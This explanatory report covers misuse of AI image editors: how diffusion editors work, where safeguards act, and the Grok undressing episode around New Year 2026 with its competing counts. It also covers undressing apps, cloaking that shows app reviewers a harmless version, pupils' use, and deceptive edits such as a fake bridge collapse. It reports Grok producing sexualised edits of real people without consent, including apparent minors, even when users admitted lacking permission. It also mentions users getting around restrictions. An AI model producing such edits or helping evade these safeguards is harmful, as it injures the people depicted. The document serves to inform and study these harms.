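# Misuse of AI image editors to make fake or harmful pictures, and the safeguards against it

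## How AI photo editors work and where a safeguard can act

An instruction-based editor is an AI model that takes a picture and a typed request, such as "remove the hat", and returns the changed picture. People use these editors to clean up holiday photographs, change the background of a product shot or see a room in another colour. Some people misuse them to make non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude pictures of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. Some do this with an undressing app (also called a nudify app), a service that exists to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Other people use editors to make fake pictures of events that never happened, or to back up a fraud with an altered picture.

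Companies, researchers and lawmakers have proposed safeguards that act at different points between the original photograph and the person who sees the edited picture. Which safeguards can work depends a good deal on how the editor works and whose computer it runs on.

### Diffusion

The first of these editors and many later ones use diffusion, a technique in which a neural network learns to remove noise, or random speckle, from pictures. During training, a program adds noise to a picture and has the network estimate what was added. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. It repeats this with a very large number of pictures and at every level of noise, from faint speckle to pure static. To make a new picture, the program starts with static, removes a little of the noise the network estimates, and repeats until a clean picture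 remains.

Text steers the process because the network receives a caption along with the noisy picture. After enough examples, its estimate of what counts as noise depends on the words, so static paired with the caption "a dog on a lawn" resolves into a dog on a lawn. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, works on a compressed version of the picture, which takes much less computation. An encoder produces the compressed version, and a decoder expands it back into pixels.

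### InstructPix2Pix and its training pairs

In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) turned a model that draws pictures from captions into an editor by training it on examples that each contained a picture before the edit, an instruction, and the picture afterwards. A survey of the field, *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024), calls theirs the first study to learn editing from human instructions.

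Examples of that sort were hard to collect in bulk, so the Berkeley researchers made them with two existing models. They started with the text, taking 700 captions from LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web, and writing an instruction and a new caption for each by hand. For example, the caption "photograph of a girl riding a horse" might get the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and the new caption "photograph of a girl riding a dragon". They then fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on these 700 examples and had it write more, which gave them 454,445. Since the captions came from the web, some named real people. For a caption about the actress Kate Hudson arriving at the Golden Globes, GPT-3 wrote an instruction to make her look like a zombie.

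Next, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to turn each pair of captions into a pair of pictures. Text-to-image models can produce very different pictures from nearly identical captions, and a "before" and "after" showing two different girls on two different hillsides would teach a model nothing about editing. The researchers therefore used Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses part of the first picture's internal computation while the model generates the second, so that the two share a composition. The right amount of sharing varies, and the researchers could not determine it from the captions. Changing a horse into a dragon, for example, requires less sharing than changing a grey cat into a black one. So they generated 100 pairs of pictures for each pair of captions, each with a random amount of sharing. They then used CLIP, a model that places images and text on a common scale, to filter the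 pairs by how well the change between the pictures matched the change between the captions.

The editor started from Stable Diffusion's weights (the numbers set during a network's training), with extra inputs added for the "before" picture. It was trained only on synthetic pictures but also worked on real photographs, and it finished an edit in seconds.

An editor has two things to obey, the photograph and the instruction, and they pull against each other. InstructPix2Pix handles this with a separate strength for each:

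$$\hat{n} = n_{\text{none}} + s_I\,(n_{\text{photo}} - n_{\text{none}}) + s_T\,(n_{\text{both}} - n_{\text{photo}})$$

Here $s_I$ is the strength of the photograph and $s_T$ is the strength of the instruction. At each step the program runs the network three times on the same noisy picture, and each run estimates the noise. The network receives blanks in place of the photograph and the instruction for $n_{\text{none}}$, the uploaded photograph and a blank instruction for $n_{\text{photo}}$, and both the photograph and the instruction for $n_{\text{both}}$. The program then uses the adjusted estimate, $\hat{n}$. The first bracket is the difference that the photograph makes, and the second is the further difference that the instruction makes once the network has the photograph. If both strengths equal 1, the other terms cancel and leave $n_{\text{both}}$. Larger values exaggerate the differences.

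Raising $s_I$ keeps the result closer to the uploaded photograph, and raising $s_T$ makes it follow the instruction more strongly. When Brooks and colleagues held $s_T$ at 7.5 and varied $s_I$ between 1.0 and 2.2, results that matched the original more closely carried out the edit less fully. They had trained the model to handle blank inputs by leaving out the photograph in 5% of training examples, the instruction in another 5%, and both in a further 5%. Later editors work differently internally but still take a photograph and an instruction.

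### Hosted and open-weight editors

In 2025 image editing moved into chatbots, so people no longer had to look for a separate tool to alter a photograph. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image model early that year and opened it to developers in April as gpt-image-1, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Later that year Google released its own series, nicknamed Nano Banana, for the Gemini chatbot. Elon Musk's company xAI has an equivalent, Imagine, in its chatbot Grok. By the time Images 2.0 appeared in 2026, OpenAI's image model had become one capability of a larger platform rather than a standalone product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

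As of early December 2026, the current versions are OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September; Google's Nano Banana 2.1; and Grok's Imagine Image 2.0, from August. Nano Banana 2.1 reached Google Pics, Google's app for making and editing images, in mid-November (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*). People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's image models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), though that figure does not separate edits from new pictures.

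All of these are hosted editors, which run on the computers of their provider (the company that develops an AI system or places it on the market), so the provider can inspect and refuse requests. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight editor and run it privately, with no provider to inspect or refuse requests. Two well-known examples from 2025 are Qwen-Image-Edit, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and FLUX Kontext, from the German company Black Forest Labs.

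*EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) described open-weight editors as lagging behind the closed models of OpenAI and Google, and attributed the closed models' progress partly to better private training data. It is hard to say how large the gap is now. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs released a new open-weight editor, FLUX 3 Image Klein, which beat larger open models in the company's internal evaluations. It also rated above the two closed models in the comparison, but neither came from OpenAI or Google (Black Forest Labs, *FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026). Some configurations of the editor run on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory, according to movetheneedle.news (*Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation*, 2026).

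The same model can be available both as a hosted service and as a download, so researchers can see what hosting adds. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor and a local copy of the downloadable model underneath it on the same 5,940 combinations of picture and instruction. Half of the pictures were unsafe (violent, hateful or sexual, for instance), and a third of the instructions asked for something harmful. The local copy returned an edited picture every time. The hosted editor blocked 6.8% of the requests, always with an error message, and the researchers could not see what caused the errors.

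The blocking must therefore come from what Alibaba has added around the model. Yang and colleagues use the word "system" for the model, filters and wrapper together. This distinction is useful because a person who downloads the model does not get the rest of the system. Hosting a model lets a provider refuse requests, but the low figure shows that Alibaba was making little use of this.

### Why an edited photograph deceives differently

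When a model generates a whole picture, it has to invent the face, the street, the shadows and the lettering on the shop signs, and a mistake in any of them can reveal that the picture is fake. In an edited photograph, nearly all of these details are real. The photograph shows a real person on a real street, in the light of that day, and a sceptical viewer who compares the background with a map will find that it matches. Only the altered part is false, and it may be quite small.

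InstructPix2Pix starts from static and redraws the entire frame with the photograph as a guide, so even the parts nobody wanted to change are close copies rather than the original pixels. These copies can differ visibly from the original, and a changed earring or a rearranged bookshelf is a clue for anyone who has the original to compare. Gangwar calls unrequested changes of this kind a common issue with AI editors.

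Providers have been working to stop editors from making changes the user didn't request. Google advertises fewer of them in Nano Banana 2.1, and OpenAI advertises edits that alter only what the user asked for. Grok has a "magic wand" that edits the region a user points at and leaves everything else alone, according to xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026). In a study by Wu and colleagues, trained annotators scored edited pictures partly on whether they were free of unprompted changes. Honest users want this precision, but it also preserves the believable parts of a forgery. Experiments are needed to measure how often such forgeries fool people.

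People have manipulated photographs since the 19th century, and AI editors mostly change how much skill and time it takes. To add a stranger to a group portrait by hand, a retoucher has to cut out the figure, match its light and grain to the scene, paint a shadow and repair the edges. This takes practice, and a convincing result can take hours.

The face-swapping programs that spread from late 2017, such as FakeApp and later DeepFaceLab, removed much of the need for skill but still required a lot of preparation. In a typical design, one network reduces a face to a compact description, and another, trained on pictures of the target, rebuilds it as the target's face. Good results often required hours of footage of that person. Some phone apps soon needed only a single picture, but they could only insert the face into ready-made clips.

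An instruction-based editor needs only a photograph and one sentence describing the change. In 2022, InstructPix2Pix already let users edit a picture without outlining the area to change, supplying more pictures or retraining anything. Editing has also become fast. According to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), a hosted editor the company released this December returns a picture in about 3 seconds.

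### One edit, from upload to viewer

Suppose a man uses a hosted editor to remove the litter bin behind his sister in a beach photograph. The picture passes through seven steps, and a different safeguard can act at each.

1. He uploads the photograph. Photo immunisation could act here: it is a faint disturbance that someone adds to a photograph in advance so that AI editors fail to edit it well.
2. The provider checks the request. A content filter, which is software that checks the request, the uploaded picture or the result and can block it, should let this one through, and blocking it would be over-refusal, the blocking of a harmless request.
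3. The model redraws the beach without the bin. The safeguard at this point dates from before the model's release, when the provider can filter harmful pictures out of the training data, as Google DeepMind does for Nano Banana 2.
4. The provider checks the result. A content filter can examine the finished picture too, and one editor with filters on both prompt and output is the subject of Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*.
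5. The provider marks the picture. It can hide an invisible watermark in the pixels, a signal that a matching detector can read, and attach provenance metadata, a signed record of how the file was made and changed, usually under a standard called C2PA; OpenAI does both.
6. The man posts the picture on a social network. The network can use hash matching, which compares short fingerprints of pictures, to recognise copies of one that it already knows to be abusive.
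7. A friend sees the picture. She can look for the marks with a checking tool, such as the one for Google's SynthID watermark that features in Google's *Nano Banana 2*.

The steps are not always separate. Grok's Imagine is part of the social network X, so a user can make a picture and publish it in the same place. One company is then responsible for every step from making the picture to showing it to viewers. According to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, X users exploited Grok in late 2025 to produce sexualised images of real people, including children.

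With an open-weight editor the chain is shorter, because the man runs the model on his own computer and no provider checks his request, inspects the result or marks the picture. If the download includes a filter or a watermarking step, he can usually switch it off. The model still reflects whatever the provider did to the training data, but users may undo this by training it further on their own pictures. FLUX 3 Image Klein comes with a base version meant for further training. Immunisation can still work because it is part of the photograph. The social network can also still run its checks, although the friend who looks for a watermark will probably find none.

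Laws act on people and companies, not on the picture itself. A legislature can place duties on providers or even ban undressing apps. These rules mainly affect the steps that a provider controls. A legislature can also punish the person who made or posted the picture, whichever editor they used, if the police can identify them.

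## Sexualised edits of real people: what has been counted

Most misuse of image editors happens in private, so it can't be counted. The main exception came around New Year 2026, when users of X asked Grok to undress people in photographs and the chatbot's account posted the results publicly. Several groups collected these posts. The two largest estimates differ by more than a million pictures, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

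### The Grok episode

Reporters first noticed in May 2025 that an X user could reply to a woman's photograph, tag the chatbot Grok and ask it to take her clothes off, and it would post an altered picture of her in a bikini or lingerie. In August, xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult material, including nudity, to Grok's website. Requests to undress people on X grew throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates online platforms. On 28 December, Grok's account posted an "apology" for sexualised images of two girls aged between 12 and 16.

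A day later X added a button that let users alter a photograph on the site with one click and a short instruction. The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that demand rose sharply after Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. A plain request such as "put her in a bikini" was enough to get a sexualised edit.

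On 9 January X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers (Conger and colleagues give the date as 8 January). Before the change, verified users had requested 22% of the pictures in AI Forensics' data, and afterwards they requested nearly all of them. But people who paid nothing could still edit pictures and undress people in them through the edit button, Grok's website and Grok's app, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026).

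*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a non-profit that investigates online abuse, describes how a staff member had the website put a childhood photograph of themselves into a bikini without logging in or showing identification. On the day the paid-only limit was introduced, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make child sexual abuse material.

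On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. AI Forensics found that around half of the Grok pictures it had collected in late December showed people in minimal attire, compared with fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January. X made its announcement only on the second of those days, so the paid-only limit or some unannounced change had probably already caused much of the drop. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still showed people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

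The January restrictions did not cover Grok's own website and app, where the pictures were far more explicit. On 19 January AI Forensics was still finding sexual images, made with Imagine, of people who appeared to be minors. Earlier that month, users of a dark-web forum shared criminal imagery of girls that they said they had made with Grok, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026). The foundation, a British organisation that works to remove such material, had only the users' word that they had used Grok.

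In February Reuters published a more direct test. Six men and three women on its staff gave Grok photographs with invented stories about the people in them, and said these people had not consented to any editing. Sometimes they added that the person was shy or had been a victim of abuse. When one reporter asked for a bikini picture of a friend's sister and admitted not having her permission, Grok produced it. The reporters ran the test after X had announced its restrictions, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The protection also differed between men and women, judging by Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026).

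By 19 March, xAI had closed Imagine to non-subscribers on the website and app as well. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, along with public guides to getting around the restrictions. The pictures may have been made before the restrictions, so this finding is better evidence of how well xAI removed old pictures than of how easily users could make new ones. The finding also predates the current version of Imagine.

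xAI has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. In November it said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok, and that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics", according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Virginia and Oregon had just sued the company, and New Mexico followed on 1 December with a suit that also names Musk personally (MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026)).

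### How many pictures

The largest figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation. It took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. It counted a picture as sexualised if, for example, it showed a person in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. With the help of an AI tool, the researchers put 12,995 pictures in this category, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. They then scaled the share up to the whole:

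$$\frac{12{,}995}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}$$

The published results imply a total of about 4.62 million pictures before rounding, so each picture in the sample represents about 231 on X. Because the sample is so large, random sampling error could move the estimate by only about 31,000 in either direction, or 1% (at the 95% confidence level).

It matters more for the pictures of children. CCDH found 101 sexualised pictures of people who appeared to be under 18, and 101 times 231 is about 23,300. The count of something rare varies from one random sample to the next by roughly its own square root, which here is about 10. The 95% range is therefore

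$$101 \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{101} \approx 81 \text{ to } 121$$

pictures in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X.

This range accounts only for chance in the choice of pictures, not for mistakes in sorting them, which can be serious for a rare category. If the sorting had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other 19,899 pictures, about 20 of the 101 would be errors. Missed pictures would make the estimate too low. The apparent age of a person in an AI-made picture is also hard to judge.

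Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. CCDH's number does not directly contradict his statement, because its category includes children in swimwear or underwear, and its researchers took steps to avoid viewing material that might be illegal. Of the 101 pictures, 29 were still publicly accessible on X on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

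Conger and colleagues made a separate estimate for the New York Times that covered only women. They analysed 525,000 pictures that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out the pictures that contained women, another judged whether those were sexual, and the reporters checked a selection by eye. They estimated that at least 41% of the pictures were sexualised pictures of women. Applying that share to the more than 4.4 million pictures Grok posted in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, they arrived at a total of at least 1.8 million.

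*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published by AI Forensics, is the earliest of the three analyses. It covers 20,000 pictures from 25 December to 1 January, requested by about 8,500 users. Bouchaud used one of Google's Gemini models to record whether each picture contained a person, how old they looked and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 pictures gave similar proportions. Minimal attire appeared in 53% of the pictures, and 81% of those showed women. Bouchaud collected the pictures without filtering for content but did not claim the set was complete or representative, so did not scale the result up to all of X.

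CIR collected requests that users made to Grok during a single hour on 7 January. Of these, 1,168 were about pictures of women and 457 about pictures of men, so women made up 72%. Among the requests about women, 98% were sexual, compared with 66% of those about men, but requests about men more often aimed to humiliate. CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, which favours abusive ones, so its figures describe the abuse but cannot show what share of all requests were abusive. A PhD researcher at Trinity College Dublin gathered another sample of posts. Nearly three-quarters of them were requests for Grok to add or remove clothing in pictures of real women or minors without their consent, the Guardian reported on 8 January.

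| Count | Dates | Material | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | 20,000 pictures, drawn at random from about 4.6 million | Sexualised pictures of men, women and children | 65%, or about 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec to 8 Jan | 525,000 pictures from 1 to 7 Jan | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | 20,000 pictures | People in minimal attire | 53%, not scaled up |
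| CIR | One hour on 7 Jan | 1,625 requests, found by keyword | Requests about women and about men | 72% about women |

### Why the counts differ

Most of the gap between three million and 1.8 million arises because CCDH also counted men and children. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's figure for women alone was just under two million, close to the New York Times estimate. In Bouchaud's data, about 43% of pictures (81% of 53%) showed women in minimal attire. Three groups using different tools and somewhat different dates thus found similar shares for women.

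The dates explain less. CCDH's period began two days before Conger and colleagues' did, but those days came before the surge, and the two totals for all Grok pictures differ by only about 200,000. Bouchaud's period ended just as the surge began, but about half of the pictures already showed people in minimal attire. The surge therefore seems to have expanded an existing use of Grok more than it created a new one.

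"Minimal attire" and CCDH's "revealing clothing" both include an ordinary swimsuit, so the counts may include harmless edits. If a woman posted a beach photograph of herself and asked Grok to improve the sunset, both methods could have counted the result. They would also have counted a picture of a stranger whom Grok had undressed without her knowledge.

The difference is largest for children. Bouchaud reported that 2% of the pictures, or about 400, showed people who looked 18 or younger, but this included children in ordinary clothes. A manual search of this group found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH's 101 pictures are 0.5% of a sample of the same size. CCDH used a wider definition and covered a later period, but with numbers this small, differences in judging age could also explain much of the gap.

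None of the picture counts measures how many real people Grok undressed without their consent. CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests. The Independent reported that CCDH could not tell which pictures were edits and which Grok had made from scratch, whether a photograph was already sexualised, or whether the person in it had agreed. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that some requests came from adult performers, who asked Grok to undress their own pictures to attract attention, and that some of the accounts doing this belonged to AI-generated characters. Several pictures can also show the same person, so the number of people affected must be smaller than the number of pictures.

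There is still good reason to think that a large share were non-consensual. In Bouchaud's sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were to someone else's post. These figures cover all mentions, including ordinary questions (AI Forensics' later brief wrongly describes all 50,000 as image requests), but at least a quarter of the posts asked for a picture. Only 6% of the pictures showed a public figure whom the model recognised, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users. Bouchaud also found that teenagers had posted photographs of themselves with harmless requests, such as to appear as a ballerina, that strangers had then replied with sexual requests, and that Grok had carried out both.

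The number of non-consensual edits on X in those days was therefore probably very large, but nobody has measured it. Measuring it would require matching a random sample of pictures with the original photographs and the requests, and asking at least some of the people shown whether they had consented. All these counts also leave out whatever users made in private on Grok's website and app.

### The trade in undressing apps

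Other popular chatbots have had the same problem on a less visible scale. WIRED found that people had also used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make non-consensual sexualised images, as Indicator noted in its January briefing. Undressing apps, by contrast, sell the ability to make such images. Many charge by the picture, through credits bought in advance. Bot Mutiny's *Network of 400+ Apps and Domains* (2026) describes one app that sells 130 coins for about $4 and has a hidden section selling "diamonds" for making sexual images.

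The sellers find many of their customers through ads on large platforms. In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued the Hong Kong maker of an app called CrushAI, which had run more than 87,000 ads across at least 135 Facebook pages, according to The Next Web (2026). The ads have continued, and Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports at least 4,431 that had appeared since 4 December. Some led to services that sought payment but did not seem to deliver any nudes, so the number of ads is a poor guide to the number of working tools. X has the same problem, separate from Grok. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, quotes a post that invited readers to see a neighbour or a girl they knew without clothes.

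The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found 332 ads on Meta's platforms in 2026 that contained child sexual abuse material. Some used photographs of real children, including a young member of a European royal family (Ars Technica, *This is the AI men actually use*, 2026). Meta took days to remove the ads.

App stores also bring customers to undressing apps, although Apple and Google both forbid them. For the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design*, researchers searched the stores for words such as "undress". The stores returned working undressing apps, showed ads for some of them and suggested similar search terms.

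The money involved is hard to estimate. In October 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported that 135 apps with undressing functions had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue between them (*Broken Promises*, 2026). Those totals cover all use of the apps, including by customers who only wanted ordinary edits. An investigation earlier that year found 38 such apps with 483 million downloads (Gangwar, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, 2026). The difference mostly reflects which apps the researchers included, so it is not good evidence of growth.

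### Apps with an innocent front

Some sellers hide what they are selling. In November 2026 WIRED and AI Forensics described a network of more than 400 apps and web domains that were disguised as everyday tools, such as pet portrait, language lesson and workout apps. When someone installs one of these apps, it sends a server an identifying code, the user's language and where the user came from. The server's response determines which of two versions the app shows.

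People who find the app by browsing the store get the harmless version, but those who arrive through one of the network's ads on Facebook or Instagram may get a web page, loaded inside the app, with dozens of pornographic templates into which they can insert someone's photograph. Bouchaud, who led the research at AI Forensics, told WIRED that clicking an ad appeared to be one of the triggers. An app-store reviewer who installs the app in the normal way therefore sees only the harmless version.

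Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it the domains, according to *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the investigation. Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers had changed the web content afterwards. Google had taken down most of the related apps before WIRED contacted it. Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and other assets linked to the domains and had blocked 209 apps from advertising.

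The researchers traced the network through settings on its websites, which listed 444 apps. As far as anyone knows, the stores never offered all of these at once. Google Play had 27 of them on 11 September 2026, and Apple's store had 21. The researchers also found more than 84,000 ads since January that fitted the network's pattern. An operator who loses an app can publish another under a new name, so the number available on a given day is a poor measure of how many people the network reaches.

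### Use among school pupils

ClothOff is the best-known undressing service, largely because of how pupils have used it. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo, some as young as 11, learned that boys had used it to turn their social-media photographs into fake nudes. In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the company behind ClothOff, alleging that a classmate had used it on one of her Instagram photographs when she was 14.

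Pupils can easily get such tools. For *Broken Promises*, the Tech Transparency Project set up four test accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy. It was able to download dozens of undressing apps with them, whether or not parental controls were on. Apple and Google later removed some of the apps from their stores, but the copies on the test phones kept working.

Survey estimates of how many minors are affected vary widely. The highest recent figures come from George Mason University, which surveyed 557 American teenagers. More than half said they had used an undressing tool to make at least one image of themselves or someone else, and more than a third said they had been victims of one, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). The figure for use includes teenagers who only edited pictures of themselves, so the share who edited pictures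 of other people may be below half.

The child-protection non-profit Thorn had found a much lower rate in 2024, when about 6% of the 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 it surveyed said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Chance cannot explain the gap, because a random sample of 557 people should come within about four percentage points of the truth. The tools spread between the two surveys, which may explain part of it. The surveys also covered different age groups, and they may have worded their questions and recruited participants differently. Even the lower figure would mean about one or two pupils in a class of 25. The experience therefore seems common among American teenagers, but the surveys do not establish that a third of them have had it.

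### Effects on the people in the pictures

Most of what is known about the effects comes from people who have spoken publicly. Dixon, an author whom the news agency AFP interviewed in January 2026, had posted a few photographs of herself in gym clothes and a bikini. Users first had Grok change her hair or make-up. Their requests then "really escalated", she said, and became sexual. Grok refused at least one, for a scene of sexual violence. Because the chatbot posts its pictures as replies, Dixon saw many of them in the comments on her own page (SpaceDaily).

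A person whose picture goes through a private undressing app may never find out, or may find out only when someone shares the result. On X, the person in the photograph and her followers could see the picture within moments. Bouchaud told AFP that public posting carries a higher risk of direct harassment than private apps do. Some women also replied publicly. After telling the chatbot to delete a sexualised picture of her, one wrote, "I didn’t give you my permission," in a post from 5 January that Conger and colleagues quote.

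Other users often blamed the women. CIR's analysts saw users ask why women who had posted a professional portrait or a photograph in a wedding dress had put a picture of themselves online. Defenders of people who share real intimate pictures without consent have long asked a similar question, which is why the victim took the picture at all. To avoid sexualised edits, a woman would have to stay out of public photographs altogether.

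People who speak up may face further harm. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said that users had used Grok to sexualise pictures of her, including one from her childhood. She also said that she could no longer earn money from her X account after she complained, according to Indicator.

These accounts come from people who chose to come forward, several of whom have a public profile. They are enough to establish that the harm is real and can include humiliation in front of friends and strangers, even when everyone knows the picture is fake. But readers cannot tell from them how often the harm lasts, or how a 14-year-old girl is affected when people at her school see the picture.

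## Edited photographs used for deception, fraud and harassment

Nobody has counted non-sexual misuse of image editors the way researchers counted Grok's public posts. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases that journalists and fact-checkers exposed. Insurers publish fraud totals, but these do not separate edited pictures from other kinds of fraud.

### Celebrity photographs altered for money

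In autumn 2026, accounts on X posted real paparazzi photographs of celebrities with a few details changed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, compared many of them with the originals. On 2 November, an account called Prince Uk posted pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus looking unhealthily thin and blamed a divorce. A week later, she appeared several sizes larger in the account's posts. A reverse-image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online, led to the original photograph, which showed the writer and actress Lena Dunham before someone replaced her face with Cyrus's.

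Other edits were smaller. One set of pictures replaced the water bottle in the singer Billie Eilish's hand with a cigarette. In another, Cyrus appeared to kiss a "mystery woman" because the editor had replaced Cyrus's fiancé but kept his clothes. Some accounts edited out men's shirts. Tech Times UK's *Fake AI Photos of Callum Turner With Dua Lipa* (2026) describes pictures of the actor Callum Turner walking shirtless through New York beside his fully dressed wife, and of the singer Harry Styles with his real tattoos still in place. The writer Sarah Hagi, who drew attention to the shirtless pictures in October, thought people fell for them because so much of each one was real.

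The motive was probably money. X pays verified accounts when their posts go viral, and the accounts Harrison Dupré examined tended to be verified. Many were based in Africa, often in Nigeria, according to X's account information, and they regularly commented on one another's posts. Nobody has published what they earned or how many viewers they deceived. The false stories about celebrities included illnesses, affairs and miscarriages, and one picture showed a singer's 14-year-old daughter smoking. X seemed to have suspended one of the accounts by early November, but Tech Times UK could not confirm that the edited pictures were why.

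### Fake pictures of news events

A fake picture of a bridge in Lancaster, in north-west England, is one of the few cases with measured disruption. It spread online soon after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook the area on the night of 3 December 2025, and it showed part of the city's Carlisle Bridge collapsed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and stopped all trains over the bridge, according to the fact-checking site Misbar (2025). Engineers went to the bridge and found it intact. The line was closed for about an hour and a half, and 32 passenger and freight services ran late, 1News (2025) reported.

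The rail minister, Lord Hendy, told Parliament in a written answer that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public (Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025)). A hoax call might therefore have stopped the trains too. A tool for detecting fakes may also not have saved much time, since a railway has good reason to inspect a bridge after an earthquake anyway.

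A wartime fake reached far more people. In early March 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, the state-aligned newspaper Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" satellite pictures on X. The newspaper said they showed American radar equipment "completely destroyed" at a base in Qatar, according to an AFP story in the Taipei Times (2026). The Australian news agency AAP found that the "before" picture showed a US naval base in Bahrain (*Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*). The German broadcaster DW matched it to a Google Earth picture from 10 February 2025, in which the vehicles stood in the same positions.

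In the "after" picture, buildings had changed shape and new ones had appeared at the edges. Google's detector also found the company's SynthID watermark in the picture. The post and its copies reportedly gained millions of views, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1494*. None of these accounts links the picture to a military or political decision.

The fake was harder to dismiss because it resembled real events. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and DW pointed to genuine satellite pictures of the damage. Two missiles had also struck the base in Qatar, according to an Al Jazeera report that AAP cited. A reader who checked only whether Iran had hit the Qatar base might therefore have trusted the picture.

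Governments have also posted altered photographs. On 22 January 2026, US Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had helped lead a protest against immigration enforcement at a Minnesota church. Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. About half an hour later, the White House posted an altered version with tears running down her face, and Vice President JD Vance reposted it, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reported that the picture had no label or visible mark to indicate the change.

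Anyone could expose this edit by comparing the two posts. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Levy Armstrong also released her own video of the arrest the next day. A White House spokesman called the picture a meme and said "the memes will continue". Levy Armstrong's lawyer said it would prejudice potential jurors, but its effect on her case is a matter of opinion. The news site The Intercept spoke to two outside defence lawyers. One thought the picture could conceivably prejudice people against her, and the other expected no meaningful sanction from a judge.

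How the White House made the picture is less certain. In The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026), reporters first got a positive result for Google's watermark, but a later test with the same tool classified the picture as authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that the edit was likely made with AI. According to Fortune (2026), the picture was one of many AI-edited images that people across the political spectrum shared that month, after shootings in Minneapolis.

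### A false face and a misidentified man

One of those shootings led to the harassment of a man who had nothing to do with it. On 7 January 2026 a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37. The agent wore a mask in eyewitness videos. X users gave Grok frames from the videos and asked it to remove the mask, and it generated the rest of his face.

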